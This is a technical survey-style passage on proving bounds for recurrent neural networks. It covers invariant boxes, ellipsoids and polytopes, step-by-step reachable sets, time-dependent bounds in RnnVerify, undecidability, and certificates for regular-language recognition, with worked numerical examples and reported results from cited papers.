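A mixed-integer solver can take time exponential in the number of binary variables, though it usually rules out most on/off patterns early. The polytope method also needs the facet directions q in advance. If these directions are also unknowns, they multiply the other unknowns and the problem is no longer linear.

The tightness of each set depends on how the units are coupled. For 100 uncoupled units that each follow h⁺ = tanh(0.5h + u), with a separate input of size at most 0.25, the reachable set fills the interior of a cube with half-width 0.437. The box is therefore exact, while the smallest ellipsoid around the cube is ten times as wide along each axis.

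An ellipsoid can give a tighter bound than a box when the weight matrix rotates the state. Let h⁺ = tanh(Wh + u) with |u| ≤ 0.02, where W rotates the plane by 45 degrees and shrinks it by a factor of 0.9. The disc of radius 0.2 is invariant, since 0.9 · 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.2. For a centred, axis-aligned square with half-width r, W rotates the corners onto the axes, so the half-width after one step is tanh(1.273r + 0.02), and the smallest invariant square has r ≈ 0.752. A regular octagon whose sides touch the disc is also invariant, and its area is only 5 per cent larger than the disc's.

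Eight facets suffice in the plane, but the number rises steeply with dimension. A polytope that contains the unit ball in 100 dimensions and fits inside the ball of radius 2 needs at least e^12.5, or about 268,000, facets. *Reach-SDP* notes that well-chosen facets can give very tight bounds, but that finding them in high dimension can be prohibitively hard and that ellipsoids scale better.

### Growing a box until it stops

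Interval iteration finds an invariant box without a solver. It starts with a box around the initial states, computes a second box that contains all successors of its states, and enlarges the first box to include the second. It repeats the last two steps until the successors lie inside the current box, which is then invariant.

For an unbiased tanh network the half-widths never exceed 1 once the start is inside the automatic tanh box, so they converge, but they may never stop growing. For example, the bounds for the unit h⁺ = tanh(0.5h + u) with |u| ≤ 0.25 approach ±0.437 without reaching it. Rounding every bound outwards to two decimals makes the iteration stop. The sequence becomes ±0.25, ±0.36, ±0.41, ±0.43, ±0.44 and ±0.44, and the repeated bound proves that the interval [−0.44, 0.44] is invariant. With ReLU units the iteration can run forever, as it must for h⁺ = max(0, h + u), which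 has no bounded invariant set.

The invariant box [−2, 2]ⁿ of the chaos-free network needs no iteration, because one can read it directly off the update of a layer:

h⁺ = f ∘ tanh(h) + i ∘ h̃,

where ∘ multiplies entry by entry. The forget gate f and the input gate i are sigmoid functions, and the candidate h̃ is the tanh of a weighted sum of the inputs plus a bias, so both terms are smaller than 1 in size whatever the weights. Iterating from this box gains little unless the gates have tighter bounds, because the equation r = 1 + tanh(r) has its solution at about 1.961.

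*Chaos-Free Networks are Stable Recurrent Neural Networks* uses the box to bound the gates. The state of one layer is the input of the next, so with network inputs between −1 and 1, every layer receives inputs between −2 and 2. This gives a largest possible forget-gate value σ̄, strictly below 1. A sufficient condition for incremental stability is then

σ̄ + ¼‖R_f‖ + ¼‖R_i‖ h̄ < 1,

where R_f and R_i are the weights from the state to the two gates, h̄ bounds the candidate and ¼ is the steepest slope of the sigmoid. The chaos-free networks trained in the paper consistently violated this condition. If the gates ignore the layer's own state, R_f and R_i vanish and the condition holds for any weights. The paper proposes this variant as the decoupled-gate network.

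### Shrinking a large region

The opposite procedure starts from a region known to be invariant and cuts pieces off. Barabanov and Prokhorov (2003), in *A new method for stability analysis of nonlinear discrete-time systems*, call it reduction of the dissipativity domain. It applies to systems whose next state is bounded, such as tanh networks.

The method starts from a region D₀ and a set of directions q. At each step, it computes the largest value of qᵀh⁺ over all h in D_k for each q, and D_{k+1} is the part of D_k where no qᵀh exceeds its largest value. All successors of D_k lie in D_{k+1}, which is a subset of D_k, so every set in the sequence is invariant. If the sets shrink to the origin, every trajectory converges there. For a driven network, maximising over the allowed inputs as well gives invariant sets, but these settle around the origin instead of shrinking to it.

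The method's success depends on the choice of directions. For the rotating network without input, the four directions along the axes leave a square that stops shrinking at ±0.73, although every trajectory converges to zero. Adding the four diagonals produces octagons that shrink by at least a factor of 0.9 per step. Barabanov and Singh report that suitable linear functions exist whenever the system has a convex Lyapunov function. Convex functions are a wider class than the quadratic functions used in the ellipsoid methods, and Barabanov and Singh point out that some stable systems have no quadratic Lyapunov function. Their result gives no upper bound on the number of facets.

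Later work tried to make the procedure faster. *Global stability analysis using the method of Reduction Of Dissipativity Domain* (2011) modified the polytope version to speed up its convergence. Jafari (2023), in *Stability Analysis of Recurrent-Neural-Based Controllers Using Dissipativity Domain*, added a version with quadratic boundaries and a hybrid that switches between the two. The speed-ups over the original polytope version were:

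| System | Improved polytopes | Quadratic | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 16 times | 75 times | 95 times |
| Unstable | 16 times | 190 times | 112 times |

The advantage depends heavily on the example. In another of Jafari's comparisons, the three newer versions detected stability in 302, 282 and 282 seconds, a difference of 7 per cent.

### Reachable sets one step at a time

Both iterations above keep a single set. One can instead compute a new set for every time step, where R₀ contains the initial states, R₁ contains all successors of states in R₀, and so on. These sets bound the state at each step up to a chosen horizon, but not beyond it.

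If R_{K+1} lies inside the union of R₀, R₁, …, R_K, then the union is invariant and bounds the hidden state at every step, not only the first K. For any k ≤ K, a state in R_k has its successor in R_{k+1}, which lies inside the union by definition when k < K and by assumption when k = K. The sets may be larger than the exact reachable sets, as long as each contains all successors of the one before.

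The union need not be convex, or even connected. For example, let h⁺ = −2 tanh(h) + u with |u| ≤ 0.1, and let h start in [1.75, 2.05]. Rounded outwards, the next set is [−2.04, −1.78] and the one after that is [1.78, 2.04], which lies inside the starting interval. The union of [1.75, 2.05] and [−2.04, −1.78] is therefore invariant, and the state changes sign at every step. A single interval or ellipsoid containing both would also contain zero, so it could not show that the sign alternates.

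Errors build up when each step discards information. In the rotating network, for states near the origin, enclosing the reachable set in a square at every step multiplies the square's half-width by 1.273 each time, while the true states shrink by a factor of 0.9. After ten steps the square is 32 times as wide as the true set.

### One semidefinite program per step

*Reach-SDP* computes such a sequence for a linear plant with a feed-forward ReLU controller. Each step solves one SDP, which takes the previous set and returns a set containing all successors of its states. For polytopes, the user fixes the facet directions and the solver minimises the offsets. For ellipsoids, the solver chooses the centre and the axes.

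The proof of each step is an S-procedure with more inequalities than the sector condition supplies. ReLU satisfies w ≥ 0, w ≥ v and the equation w² = vw, and because the last is an equation, its multiplier can have either sign. The method also links pairs of units:

(wᵢ − wⱼ)² ≤ (wᵢ − wⱼ)(vᵢ − vⱼ).

This inequality between differences holds because all units share one activation whose slope lies between 0 and 1, although products across units were invalid in the basic method. For a polytope Gh ≤ g, every entry of g − Gh is non-negative, so the product of any two entries is also non-negative, and each product enters the sum with its own multiplier. Two more ReLU layers model the actuator limits by clipping the control signal.

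The matrix in the SDP has a row for every state and neuron, two for every control input and one for the constant. Its size is the same at every step, so the computation grows linearly with the horizon. But the sets do not record which initial state led to which later state, and the looseness of one step carries into the next. *Reach-SDP* tests the method on a double integrator (a point mass under a controlled force) and on a quadrotor, to certify behaviour over a finite horizon. The union rule could extend such a certificate beyond that horizon. For ellipsoids, a sufficient check takes little computation, because the S-lemma turns containment of one ellipsoid in another into a small LMI.

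### Exact sets for ReLU networks

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, avoid the loss of information between steps. They describe each set as a hybrid zonotope, which consists of all points

G₁ξ + G₂β + c  with  A₁ξ + A₂β = b,

where every entry of ξ lies between −1 and 1 and every entry of β is exactly −1 or 1. Fixing β gives one convex piece, so p binary entries can describe up to 2ᵖ pieces. With one entry of each sort, 0.15ξ + 1.9β describes the two intervals [−2.05, −1.75] and [1.75, 2.05] from the alternating unit.

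The graph of an unstable ReLU has two straight pieces, which a hybrid zonotope represents exactly with one binary entry. Zhang and Xu use this to build the set of all pairs (x₁, x_t) of an initial state and the state at step t. Restricting x₁ to the initial set gives the forward reachable set. Restricting x_t to a target set gives the backward reachable set, which contains the initial states that reach the target at step t. Both are exact because each pair links an initial state to the state it leads to.

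The system is a closed loop of two recurrent networks, one that models a plant and one that controls it, with zero initial hidden states and no outside input. The description of the reachable set grows with time, even though the method does not unroll the loop into one long feed-forward network. Each unstable ReLU up to step t adds four continuous entries, one binary entry and three equations. In the main example, the plant is two carts joined by springs and dampers, and the plant network has four units and the controller eight.

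| Step | Unstable ReLUs so far | Largest possible number of pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 32 |
| 4 | 6 | 64 |
| 5 | 9 | 512 |

At this rate of about two per step, a run of 110 steps would need more than 200 binary entries.

Relaxing some of the ReLUs keeps the number of binary entries within a limit N set by the user. The algorithm gives every unstable ReLU with argument interval [α, β] the score −αβ/2, which is the area of its triangle relaxation. It keeps the N units with the highest scores exact and relaxes the rest. A unit with interval [−1, 3] scores 1.5 and one with [−0.1, 3] scores 0.15, so the algorithm relaxes the second unit before the first. The ranking covers all layers and steps at once, and raising N can shrink the resulting set but never enlarge it. In the cart example, N = 9 is exact and N = 2 gives a larger set. The relaxation does not shorten the set's description,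 because it turns seven binary entries into continuous ones, so that the ReLUs add 43 continuous entries instead of 36, and leaves the number of equations at 27.

Argument intervals come from CROWN, a fast bounding method that runs on a graphics processor. Loose intervals make the method treat more units as unstable, but the result stays exact. Zhang and Xu report set sizes but no run times, so the growth in binary entries is the best guide to how much computation the method needs. Verifying that the forward sets avoid an unsafe region takes one mixed-integer program per step.

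All of this holds for a fixed number of steps. Applying the union rule would require sets of the full hidden state, since two runs with the same x_t can have different hidden states and then diverge. It would also require a test of whether one non-convex set lies inside a union of others. Zhang and Xu do not attempt either.

### A decision-making network run for 110 steps

Zhang, Shinn and colleagues construct invariants from reachable sets in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis* (2020). They trained a ReLU network with seven hidden units on a neuroscience task in which a human or animal watches randomly moving dots and reports whether they drift left or right on average. A run has 10 steps of fixation, 50 of stimulus and 50 of response. One input carries the noisy motion signal, and the other switches from 0 to 1 when the response is due.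 The network chooses +1 if its output is at least 0.5 throughout the last ten steps, and −1 if its output is at most −0.5 throughout those steps.

The first property is that the network makes the matching choice if every stimulus value lies in a given range of one sign. The team tested 30 ranges. The second property, which has 48 cases, concerns whether one strong value of the opposite sign early in the stimulus can overturn the choice.

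Their basic method propagates polytopes exactly. A mixed-integer solver lists the on/off patterns that can occur in a polytope. Each pattern cuts out a smaller polytope, which the network maps linearly. In a two-unit example from the paper, three of the four patterns occur, so one polytope becomes three. With seven units, one polytope could become as many as 128 in one step. Interval bounds let the method skip pieces that are already safe.

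Two additions limit the growth in the number of pieces. The first merges pieces with a common parent into their convex hull once there are more than 50, and returns to the exact pieces only where the merged set is inconclusive (counterexample-guided refinement). The second looks for an invariant. If a polytope does not contain its own image, the method pushes the facets outwards until they cover the image, intersects the result with a bounding box and tries again, stopping when the image fits or the polytope becomes unsafe. Because the inputs change between phases, each invariant is valid for only one phase, so the method builds separate ones for the stimulus and response phases.

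Zhang and colleagues ran refinement and invariants as separate methods. Combining them often gave worse results, because the merged polytopes were too coarse a starting point for an invariant. They compared both methods with NNV, a verification toolbox that uses star sets, which represent a polytope as a linear image of a simpler one in more dimensions. Each range had a limit of 100 minutes on a single thread. The table gives the ranges solved for the first property and the average time in seconds, counting a timeout as 6,000.

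| Method | 19 easy ranges | 8 hard positive ranges | 3 hard negative ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propagation only | 19 (0.2 s) | 4 (3,105 s) | 0 (6,000 s) |
| With refinement | 19 (0.2 s) | 7 (2,217 s) | 0 (6,000 s) |
| With invariants | 19 (0.2 s) | 8 (1,134 s) | 0 (6,000 s) |
| NNV, exact | 16 (948 s) | 0 (6,000 s) | 3 (0.5 s) |
| NNV, approximate | 19 (22 s) | 3 (449 s) | 3 (0.5 s) |

The property holds in 27 of the 30 ranges and fails in three, all around the weakest positive stimulus. Interval arithmetic alone is enough for the easy ranges. In the hard positive ranges, the number of polytopes grows rapidly, and an invariant helps because the method can stop propagating any set inside it. In the hard negative ranges, the number of facets grows rapidly instead, reaching about 100,000 within 15 steps for a state with only seven coordinates. Star sets do not store the facets of the projected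 set, which explains their half-second running times. But the containment test for an invariant needs those facets, so switching to star sets would not solve this problem.

For the second property, the invariant method solved 23 of the 48 cases in an average of 804 seconds, while exact star sets solved 29 in an average of 30 seconds. The number of polytopes and the number of facets grow together for this property. SPACER, a general model checker that calculates with exact fractions, solved variants of the first property but took more than 20 hours.

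The other tools use floating-point arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues consider the errors insignificant, citing a solver precision of 10⁻⁸, but a strict proof would have to bound them. The input ranges are a larger restriction. The training stimuli have a standard deviation of 0.3 around their mean, while a range around 0.032 extends at most from 0.020 to 0.052. A typical noisy trial with that mean leaves the range almost at once, so the first property guarantees nothing about it.

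## Using an invariant set to prove a property for sequences of any length

An invariant set bounds the hidden state, but the property of interest is usually about something else, for example that a motor command never exceeds a limit. To connect the two, one first translates a violation of the property into a set of bad states. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, take this scheme from the verification of software with loops. A set S proves that the network never reaches a bad state if

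1. S contains every initial state,
2. h⁺ is in S for every h in S and every allowed input,
3. S contains no bad state.

The first two conditions imply, by induction, that the state is in S at every step, and the third ensures that no state in S is bad. None of the conditions depends on sequence length, so the proof holds for sequences of any length.

*LLM2Cert* (2026), which uses language models to construct certificates and formal tools to check them, includes tasks of this form for continuous-time systems. In one task, a six-dimensional set must contain the ball of radius 0.5 around the origin and avoid a ball of radius 0.1 centred 0.8 from the origin, which leaves a gap of 0.2 between the balls. The inputs in that task are controls, so it is enough that some choice of input keeps the state inside the set, whereas a recurrent network's state must stay inside for every allowed input.

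The third condition, that the property holds for every state in the set, is often the hardest to meet. The invariant box [−2, 2]ⁿ from *Chaos-Free Networks are Stable Recurrent Neural Networks* contains the usual initial state h = 0, but it only bounds an output that adds up 100 units with weights of ±0.1 to within ±20.

### Initial states

For an ellipsoid with centre c and a single initial state h₀, the first condition is the inequality (h₀ − c)ᵀP(h₀ − c) ≤ 1. This inequality is linear in P when c is fixed, so it can be included directly as a constraint in the semidefinite program (SDP) used to find P.

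If the initial states fill a box with half-widths rᵢ around c, the largest value of the quadratic occurs at a corner, and there are 2ⁿ corners. The S-procedure avoids listing them. It looks for a diagonal matrix T such that T − P is positive semidefinite and ΣTᵢrᵢ² ≤ 1. Then every h in the box satisfies

(h − c)ᵀP(h − c) ≤ ΣTᵢ(hᵢ − cᵢ)² ≤ 1.

Sometimes the initial state lies outside the invariant set. For example, the ellipsoid around a stored command does not contain the state before the command arrives. It is then enough to prove that every run is inside the ellipsoid after some fixed number of steps, and to check the property separately at each earlier step, for instance with the step-by-step reachable sets of the previous section. The invariant covers the rest of the run, however long it is.

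### Linear outputs

Suppose the output is y = qᵀh and the bad states are those with qᵀh > g. Every point of the ellipsoid is c + P^(−1/2)z for some z of length at most 1, so qᵀh is qᵀc plus the inner product of P^(−1/2)q with z. The inner product is largest when z points along P^(−1/2)q, which gives

max qᵀh = qᵀc + √(qᵀP⁻¹q).

The formula for the minimum has a minus sign in front of the root. The property holds at every step if the maximum is at most g. The bound on the output over the ellipsoid is exact, so any slack comes from states in the ellipsoid that the network cannot reach. If the current input also enters the output, as in y = qᵀh + dᵀu with |u| ≤ δ, the maximum increases by δ|d|.

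For the ellipse from the first section, where P has rows (5, 3) and (3, 5), P⁻¹ is 1/16 times the matrix with rows (5, −3) and (−3, 5). The sum h₁ + h₂ stays within ±0.5 and the difference h₁ − h₂ within ±1. The ellipse's bounding box has half-width 0.559 in each coordinate, so it bounds both the sum and the difference only by ±1.118. A limit of 0.6 on the sum therefore follows from the ellipse but not from its box.

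A classifier gives each label i a score qᵢᵀh + bᵢ and picks the label with the highest score. Label i beats label j throughout the run if the smallest value of (qᵢ − qⱼ)ᵀh + bᵢ − bⱼ over the ellipsoid is positive. With 20 labels, checking that one label beats all the others takes 19 evaluations of the formula. Bounding each score separately and comparing the ranges is a weaker test, because the two scores may never take their worst values at the same state.

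When the bad states form a polytope, we can minimise (h − c)ᵀP(h − c) over it by solving a convex quadratic program. The ellipsoid and the polytope are disjoint exactly when the minimum exceeds 1.

### Outputs computed by further layers

Many networks pass the hidden state through several more layers before they produce an output. The formula does not apply to them, but a single step is a feed-forward computation, so a feed-forward verifier can check whether some h in the ellipsoid and some u in the bounded input set lead to a bad output within one step. The verifier either finds such a pair or proves that none exists, in which case the property holds at every step. This query is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so it can be slow, but its size does not depend on the length of the sequence.

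Verifiers generally accept linear constraints, so they can be given the ellipsoid's bounding box instead of the ellipsoid itself. The box is simple to compute, since coordinate i stays within √((P⁻¹)ᵢᵢ) of cᵢ. The box does not have to be invariant, because a state that stays in the ellipsoid also stays in the box. For the rotating network of the previous section, the disc of radius 0.2 is invariant and the square around it is not, but every state that starts in the disc stays in the square.

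The box can be very loose in high dimension. Around a ball in 100 dimensions, its corners are ten times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball. A tighter description adds faces tangent to the ellipsoid, with normals given by the rows cᵢ of C, the first weight matrix the verifier processes. The constraint |cᵢ(h − c)| ≤ √(cᵢP⁻¹cᵢᵀ) for each row limits every activation argument to its exact range over the ellipsoid. In a ReLU network, tighter ranges leave fewer units that could be either active or inactive, and those units account for most of the verifier's computation.

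### When the set is invariant but too large

If the third condition fails, the network may still be safe, since the set can contain states that no run reaches. For example, the unit h⁺ = 0.8 tanh(h) + u with |u| ≤ 0.5 satisfies |h| ≤ 1.2 on every run from h = 0, because the exact bound is about 1.156. The global sector method gave only |h| ≤ 2.5, which is too loose to prove this property.

One remedy is to follow the set for a few steps before checking the property. All states in [−2.5, 2.5] are within ±1.290 after one step and within ±1.188 after two, so the property holds from step 2 on. It also holds at steps 0 and 1, where the state is 0 and at most 0.5 in size, respectively. For a full network, the verifier receives two copies of the network in a row. The number of copies depends on how loose the set is, not on the sequence length.

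Another remedy is to assume the property holds for the current state and prove that it holds for the next. If |h| ≤ 1.2, the next state has size at most 0.8 tanh(1.2) + 0.5 ≈ 1.167, so the interval [−1.2, 1.2] is invariant. In general, let S be an invariant set and let G be the set of all states that are not bad. If one step from any state in both S and G never leads to a bad state, then the intersection of S and G is invariant, and a run that starts in it never reaches a bad state. Even a large S is useful, because it excludes states from which a step would lead to a bad state.

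The SDP can also include the output limit as a constraint. When c is fixed and g > qᵀc, this constraint is the earlier matrix inequality that bounds the width along q, with γ = (g − qᵀc)². Any ellipsoid that satisfies the SDP's constraints then proves the property.

A counterexample from the verifier is a state in S and an input that together violate the property, but a run may never reach that state. Backward reachable sets like those of Zhang and Xu can determine whether a run reaches it in a fixed number of steps. If no run reaches the state, one can cut it off with an extra face, but the smaller set then has to pass the invariance check again.

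### Bounds that grow with time

Jacoby and colleagues also avoid repeating the network for every step, but their invariants depend on time. Their method is meant to replace unrolling, which turns T steps of a recurrent network into a feed-forward network with T copies of every unit. Verification can take time exponential in the number of units, so unrolling is practical only for small networks and short sequences.

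Their construction, the snapshot network, has one copy of the network. Each stored value becomes an ordinary input, and one further input represents time. The verifier treats time as a real number between 1 and T. An invariant tells it which stored values are possible at each time. After k inputs, it has the form

α_l k ≤ h ≤ α_u k

for each unit, with two slopes to be found. (The paper writes t − 1 for k, because the stored value at time t comes from the step before.) The three conditions carry over to pairs of a state and a time. The pair (0, 0) satisfies the bounds, and the verifier itself proves that the bounds at k imply those at k + 1. A second query then checks the output property for all times up to T.

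For a single unit, binary search finds the upper slope. It raises the slope if the candidate line is not an invariant, and lowers it if the line is an invariant but does not prove the property.

With several coupled units, the slopes depend on one another. Take

h₁⁺ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − u),  h₂⁺ = max(0, −h₁ + h₂ + u),  |u| ≤ 3,

which resembles the two-unit example in the paper. Since h₁ ≥ 0, the second unit satisfies h₂ ≤ 3k. The first can then gain up to 3k + 3 in the step after k inputs, so a line through zero needs a slope of 3T to hold for T steps. The resulting bound on h₁ at the end of the run is 3T², or 1,200 for T = 20. Jacoby and colleagues find the slopes jointly with a mixed-integer linear program that minimises the sum of the gaps between upper and lower slopes. The program has to encode every time step, but only for one layer at a time, and it was never the bottleneck in their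 experiments.

RnnVerify, a tool that implements the method, was tested on six ReLU networks that identify a speaker from a voice recording. Each network had about 220 units, with one or two recurrent layers of 2, 4 or 8 memory units, followed by five layers without memory and 20 output labels. For each network, each of 25 fixed inputs and each length from 2 to 20 steps, the tool had to determine whether changing each input entry by up to 0.01 could make the second-placed label score higher than the winning one at the last step, for a total of 2,850 queries.

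| Result on the 2,850 queries | |
|---|---|
| Proved | 1,919 (67%) |
| Inconclusive | 931 |
| Median time | 5.39 s |
| Average time | 48.67 s |
| Longest time | 5,701 s |

An inconclusive result means either that the network is vulnerable or that the lines are too loose, and the method cannot distinguish the two. A proof rules out only the runner-up label. Ruling out every other label would take 19 queries for each input and length. Proving that the candidate bounds are invariants took 85 per cent of the running time.

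To compare RnnVerify with unrolling, Jacoby and colleagues trained a smaller network that the unrolling tool RNSVerify could handle. On a 180-step query, RnnVerify took 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify reached its 24-hour time limit. They tested the six larger networks only up to 20 steps.

RnnVerify proved fewer properties as the sequences became longer. Jacoby and colleagues attribute this to its linear bounds, which loosen at every step even though the units' actual values typically change little over time. Zhang and Xu likewise write that invariant inference in general scales better than unrolling, but that its accumulated error can make the result inconclusive. A fixed invariant set, such as the per-phase polytopes of Zhang and colleagues, does not loosen as the sequence gets longer.

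### A leaky unit and one without a leak

Suppose the unit h⁺ = max(0, 0.9h + u) starts at h = 0 and receives inputs with |u| ≤ 3. By the formula δ/(1 − w) from the first section, its smallest invariant interval is [0, 30]. After k inputs, the best bound proportional to k is h ≤ 3k, because the first input can already raise the state to 3, and 0.9 · 3k + 3 ≤ 3(k + 1) holds at every later step. This bound is tighter than the invariant interval until k = 10, after which the interval is tighter. The largest state the unit can reach after k inputs is 30(1 − 0.9ᵏ).

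| Inputs read | Line 3k | Fixed set | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 30 | 3 |
| 5 | 15 | 30 | 12.3 |
| 10 | 30 | 30 | 19.5 |
| 11 | 33 | 30 | 20.6 |
| 20 | 60 | 30 | 26.4 |
| 180 | 540 | 30 | 30.0 |

The fixed set gives the tighter bound from the eleventh step on. It proves h < 35 for sequences of any length, while the line proves it for only 11 steps. The property h < 16 is true for 7 steps, but the line proves it for only 5 and the fixed set for none.

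One can use the fixed set and the time-dependent linear bound together, and the smaller of the two bounds then holds at every step. The fixed set can be added to the snapshot network as a constraint that does not involve time, without changing the network. Jacoby and colleagues say their approach is compatible with more general templates, and they chose lines because most verifiers support linear constraints. A line with a free constant, h ≤ a + αk, would already include the fixed set as the case α = 0.

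The global ellipsoid method, with α² = 0.9 and P = 0.1, also gives |h| ≤ 30, and h ≥ 0 because ReLU outputs are nonnegative.

For any recurrent weight a between 0 and 1, the line reaches the upper end of the fixed set after 1/(1 − a) steps. With a = 0.99, the upper end is 300, and the line gives a tighter bound for the first 100 steps. In a 20-step test like the one above, a fixed set gives a tighter bound for this kind of unit only if a is below 0.95.

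If the weight is exactly 1, the unit has no bounded invariant set, as the first section showed, and the bound h ≤ 3k after k steps is exact. Jacoby and colleagues introduce their method with this example. Over five steps the state is at most 15, so an output of 16 is impossible. The proof holds only for a stated number of steps, and the property cannot be proved for all lengths because a sixth input can take the state to 18.

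With a weight of 1.1, the linear bound αk also fails for long enough sequences. The induction step from k to k + 1 requires 1.1αk + 3 ≤ α(k + 1), or α(1 − 0.1k) ≥ 3. For five steps, a slope of α = 5 suffices and gives a bound of 25, while the true maximum is 18.3. For ten steps, the slope must be at least 30, which gives a bound of 300, while the true maximum is 47.8. Beyond ten steps, no slope works, although the state is still finite at every step.

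### No method can always decide

A suitable invariant may not have a simple shape, and Jacoby and colleagues point out that finding one automatically is in general undecidable. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that even a ReLU network of width 4, applied repeatedly to its own output, can simulate any Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. With exact arithmetic, no algorithm can therefore decide for every such network whether a run ever enters a given set, because it could then also decide whether any program halts, which is impossible.

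In the paper's construction, one of the four coordinates never decreases during a run, and it stays at zero forever if and only if the initial state belongs to a certain set. Whether it ever becomes positive therefore depends on every step of the run. A single pass through a finite ReLU network cannot determine this, because no such network is zero exactly on the underlying set of valid digit codes.

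An algorithm can still be sound for unbounded time, meaning that every proof it reports is correct, if it is allowed to sometimes give no answer. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio) presents such an algorithm for agents controlled by a ReLU recurrent network, along with a mixed-integer method that is sound and complete for a bounded number of steps. Searching for invariant sets is sound in the same way. *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) uses interval analysis and the theory of monotone systems to search for such sets in loops with feed-forward controllers.

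### Regular languages and absorbing states

Formal languages are a clean way to test properties that hold at every length, because the correct answer is known for every string. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between finitely many states, and accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state. A regular language is the set of strings that some finite automaton accepts. A recurrent network generalises in length if it gives the right answer for strings far longer than those in its training data.

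*Which Regular Languages Admit Provably Correct RNN Implementations?* (Bugaud) studies plain tanh networks h⁺ = tanh(Wh + u_x), where the symbol x selects one of a few input vectors. The ICML 2026 website lists no track or workshop for the work and gives only an abstract, without proofs, so readers cannot yet use it to check the theorems claimed below.

The first claim is that length generalisation under this kind of certificate holds if and only if a forward-invariant set with positive margin exists. This presumably means a set of hidden states that no symbol leads out of and on which the readout accepts by at least some fixed amount.

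The second claim limits which languages can have such a certificate. The language's minimal automaton, the one with the fewest states, must contain an absorbing accepting state, which every symbol maps to itself. This is because if some string brings the network into the set, every continuation keeps it there, so the network accepts all of them. The automaton must then be in a state from which it accepts every continuation. A minimal automaton has only one such state, so every symbol must map it to itself.

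An invariant set can prove that a single unit recognizes the language of strings containing at least one 1, whatever their length. The unit h⁺ = tanh(2h + 3x) starts at its negative equilibrium of about −0.958 and stays there while it reads zeros. The first 1 moves it to about 0.795, which lies in the interval [0.79, 1]. This interval is invariant under both symbols, so the unit accepts from then on.

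Modular counting, conditions on the last k symbols and alternating patterns do not qualify. But the restriction concerns the certificate and not what recurrent networks can do. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) notes that a recurrent layer can implement any finite automaton if its update function is expressive enough. Two tanh units can decide whether a string of zeros and ones has an odd number of ones:

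h₁⁺ = tanh(4h₁ + 4h₂ + 4 − 8x),  h₂⁺ = tanh(−4h₁ − 4h₂ − 12 + 8x).

| State near | Ones so far | After x = 0 | After x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | even | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| (1, −1) | odd | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, 1) | odd | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) |

We can draw a box around each of the three corners, containing the states whose entries are within 0.01 of the corner's. Within a box, h₁ + h₂ differs by at most 0.02 from its value at the corner, so every argument of tanh has absolute value at least 3.92. The next state is then within 0.001 of the corner given in the table. Each symbol therefore maps each box into one of the three boxes, so their union is invariant. If the network starts at (−1, −1), the sign of h₁ + h₂ + 1 gives the correct answer for strings of any length.

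This proof uses one set for each state of the network's memory and records how each input symbol moves the hidden state between sets. A certificate that must keep the hidden state inside a single accepting set would not work here, because reading another 1 must change the output from accept to reject.

*Metric Automata Theory* uses a different notion of robustness and proves a result for a wider class of languages: xLSTM, a recent variant of the LSTM, can robustly model all star-free regular languages, a large subclass that excludes modular counting. State space models, whose state update is linear, cannot robustly recognise the flip-flop language, in which acceptance depends on which of two commands came last. This language has no absorbing accepting state because the opposite command can always follow, but the one-bit unit from the earlier section can store the latest command using one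 invariant interval for each sign.

Bugaud states in the abstract that the class of languages with an absorbing accepting state is closed under union and intersection. Under the definition given, the class is not closed under intersection. The strings that begin with a and the strings that begin with b each form a language in the class, but their intersection is empty, and the minimal automaton of the empty language has no accepting state. The claim is true if every state of the automaton must also be able to reach the absorbing one.

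Experiments support the converse conjecture, that every language in the class has a certified network, but it looks doubtful for languages that are only partly absorbing. One example is the set of strings over a and b that begin with a or contain an even number of b's. The automaton for this language enters an absorbing accepting state when the first symbol is a, but for strings that begin with b the network still has to count b's modulo 2.

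### Box and quadratic certificates for trained networks

Bugaud checks trained networks with two kinds of certificate, the first of which is a box. Kleene iteration, the general form of the box-growing procedure in the previous section, converges in about 14 rounds, with a rate of about 0.12. If each round multiplies the remaining error by this rate, 14 rounds reduce the error to about 10⁻¹³ of its initial value, close to the limit of ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

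The second is a common quadratic Lyapunov function, which uses a single matrix P for the maps of all symbols. Solving linear matrix inequalities confirmed one for 109 of 110 models, with up to 70 hidden units, where P has 2,485 free entries. Such a function cannot show that the distance between trajectories shrinks in the whole state space, because the network has to store whether the pattern has already occurred. The same limit applies to networks with several equilibria. The certificate can therefore apply only inside a region such as the accepting set.

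Bugaud's experiments cover 42 patterns with an absorbing accepting state and 12 without one. All 350 networks for the first group succeeded. In the second group, the training protocol succeeded in at most 7 per cent of cases, compared with 63 to 100 per cent for a baseline. Ordinary training can therefore probably learn these languages, and the protocol, which is designed to produce a certifiable set, seems to prevent it.

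The abstract also approximates the gap in each unit d as sech²(z̄_d)|Δz_d|. The first factor is the slope of tanh at z̄_d, so the formula is a first-order estimate of how much a change Δz_d in the argument changes the output. At an argument of 2, a shift of 1 changes the output by only about 0.07 under this estimate. A saturated unit thus barely responds to the next symbol, which helps keep the state in the accepting set. As evidence that the formula is useful, Bugaud reports a correlation of 0.743 and an F1 score of 0.872 (F1 combines precision and recall).

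A related abstract, *Combining Theory and Benchmarks for Length Generalisation*, reports 349 of 350 networks certified on 42 absorbing patterns. It also reports that certified networks trained on strings of length 15 reached 100 per cent accuracy on strings of a million symbols for all ten random seeds. The certificate uses only the network's weights, but its preconditions were confirmed by experiment on the trained models, so the guarantee depends on those checks. An invariant set whose conditions a solver has verified covers every string of every length, whereas the million-symbol test samples strings of one length.
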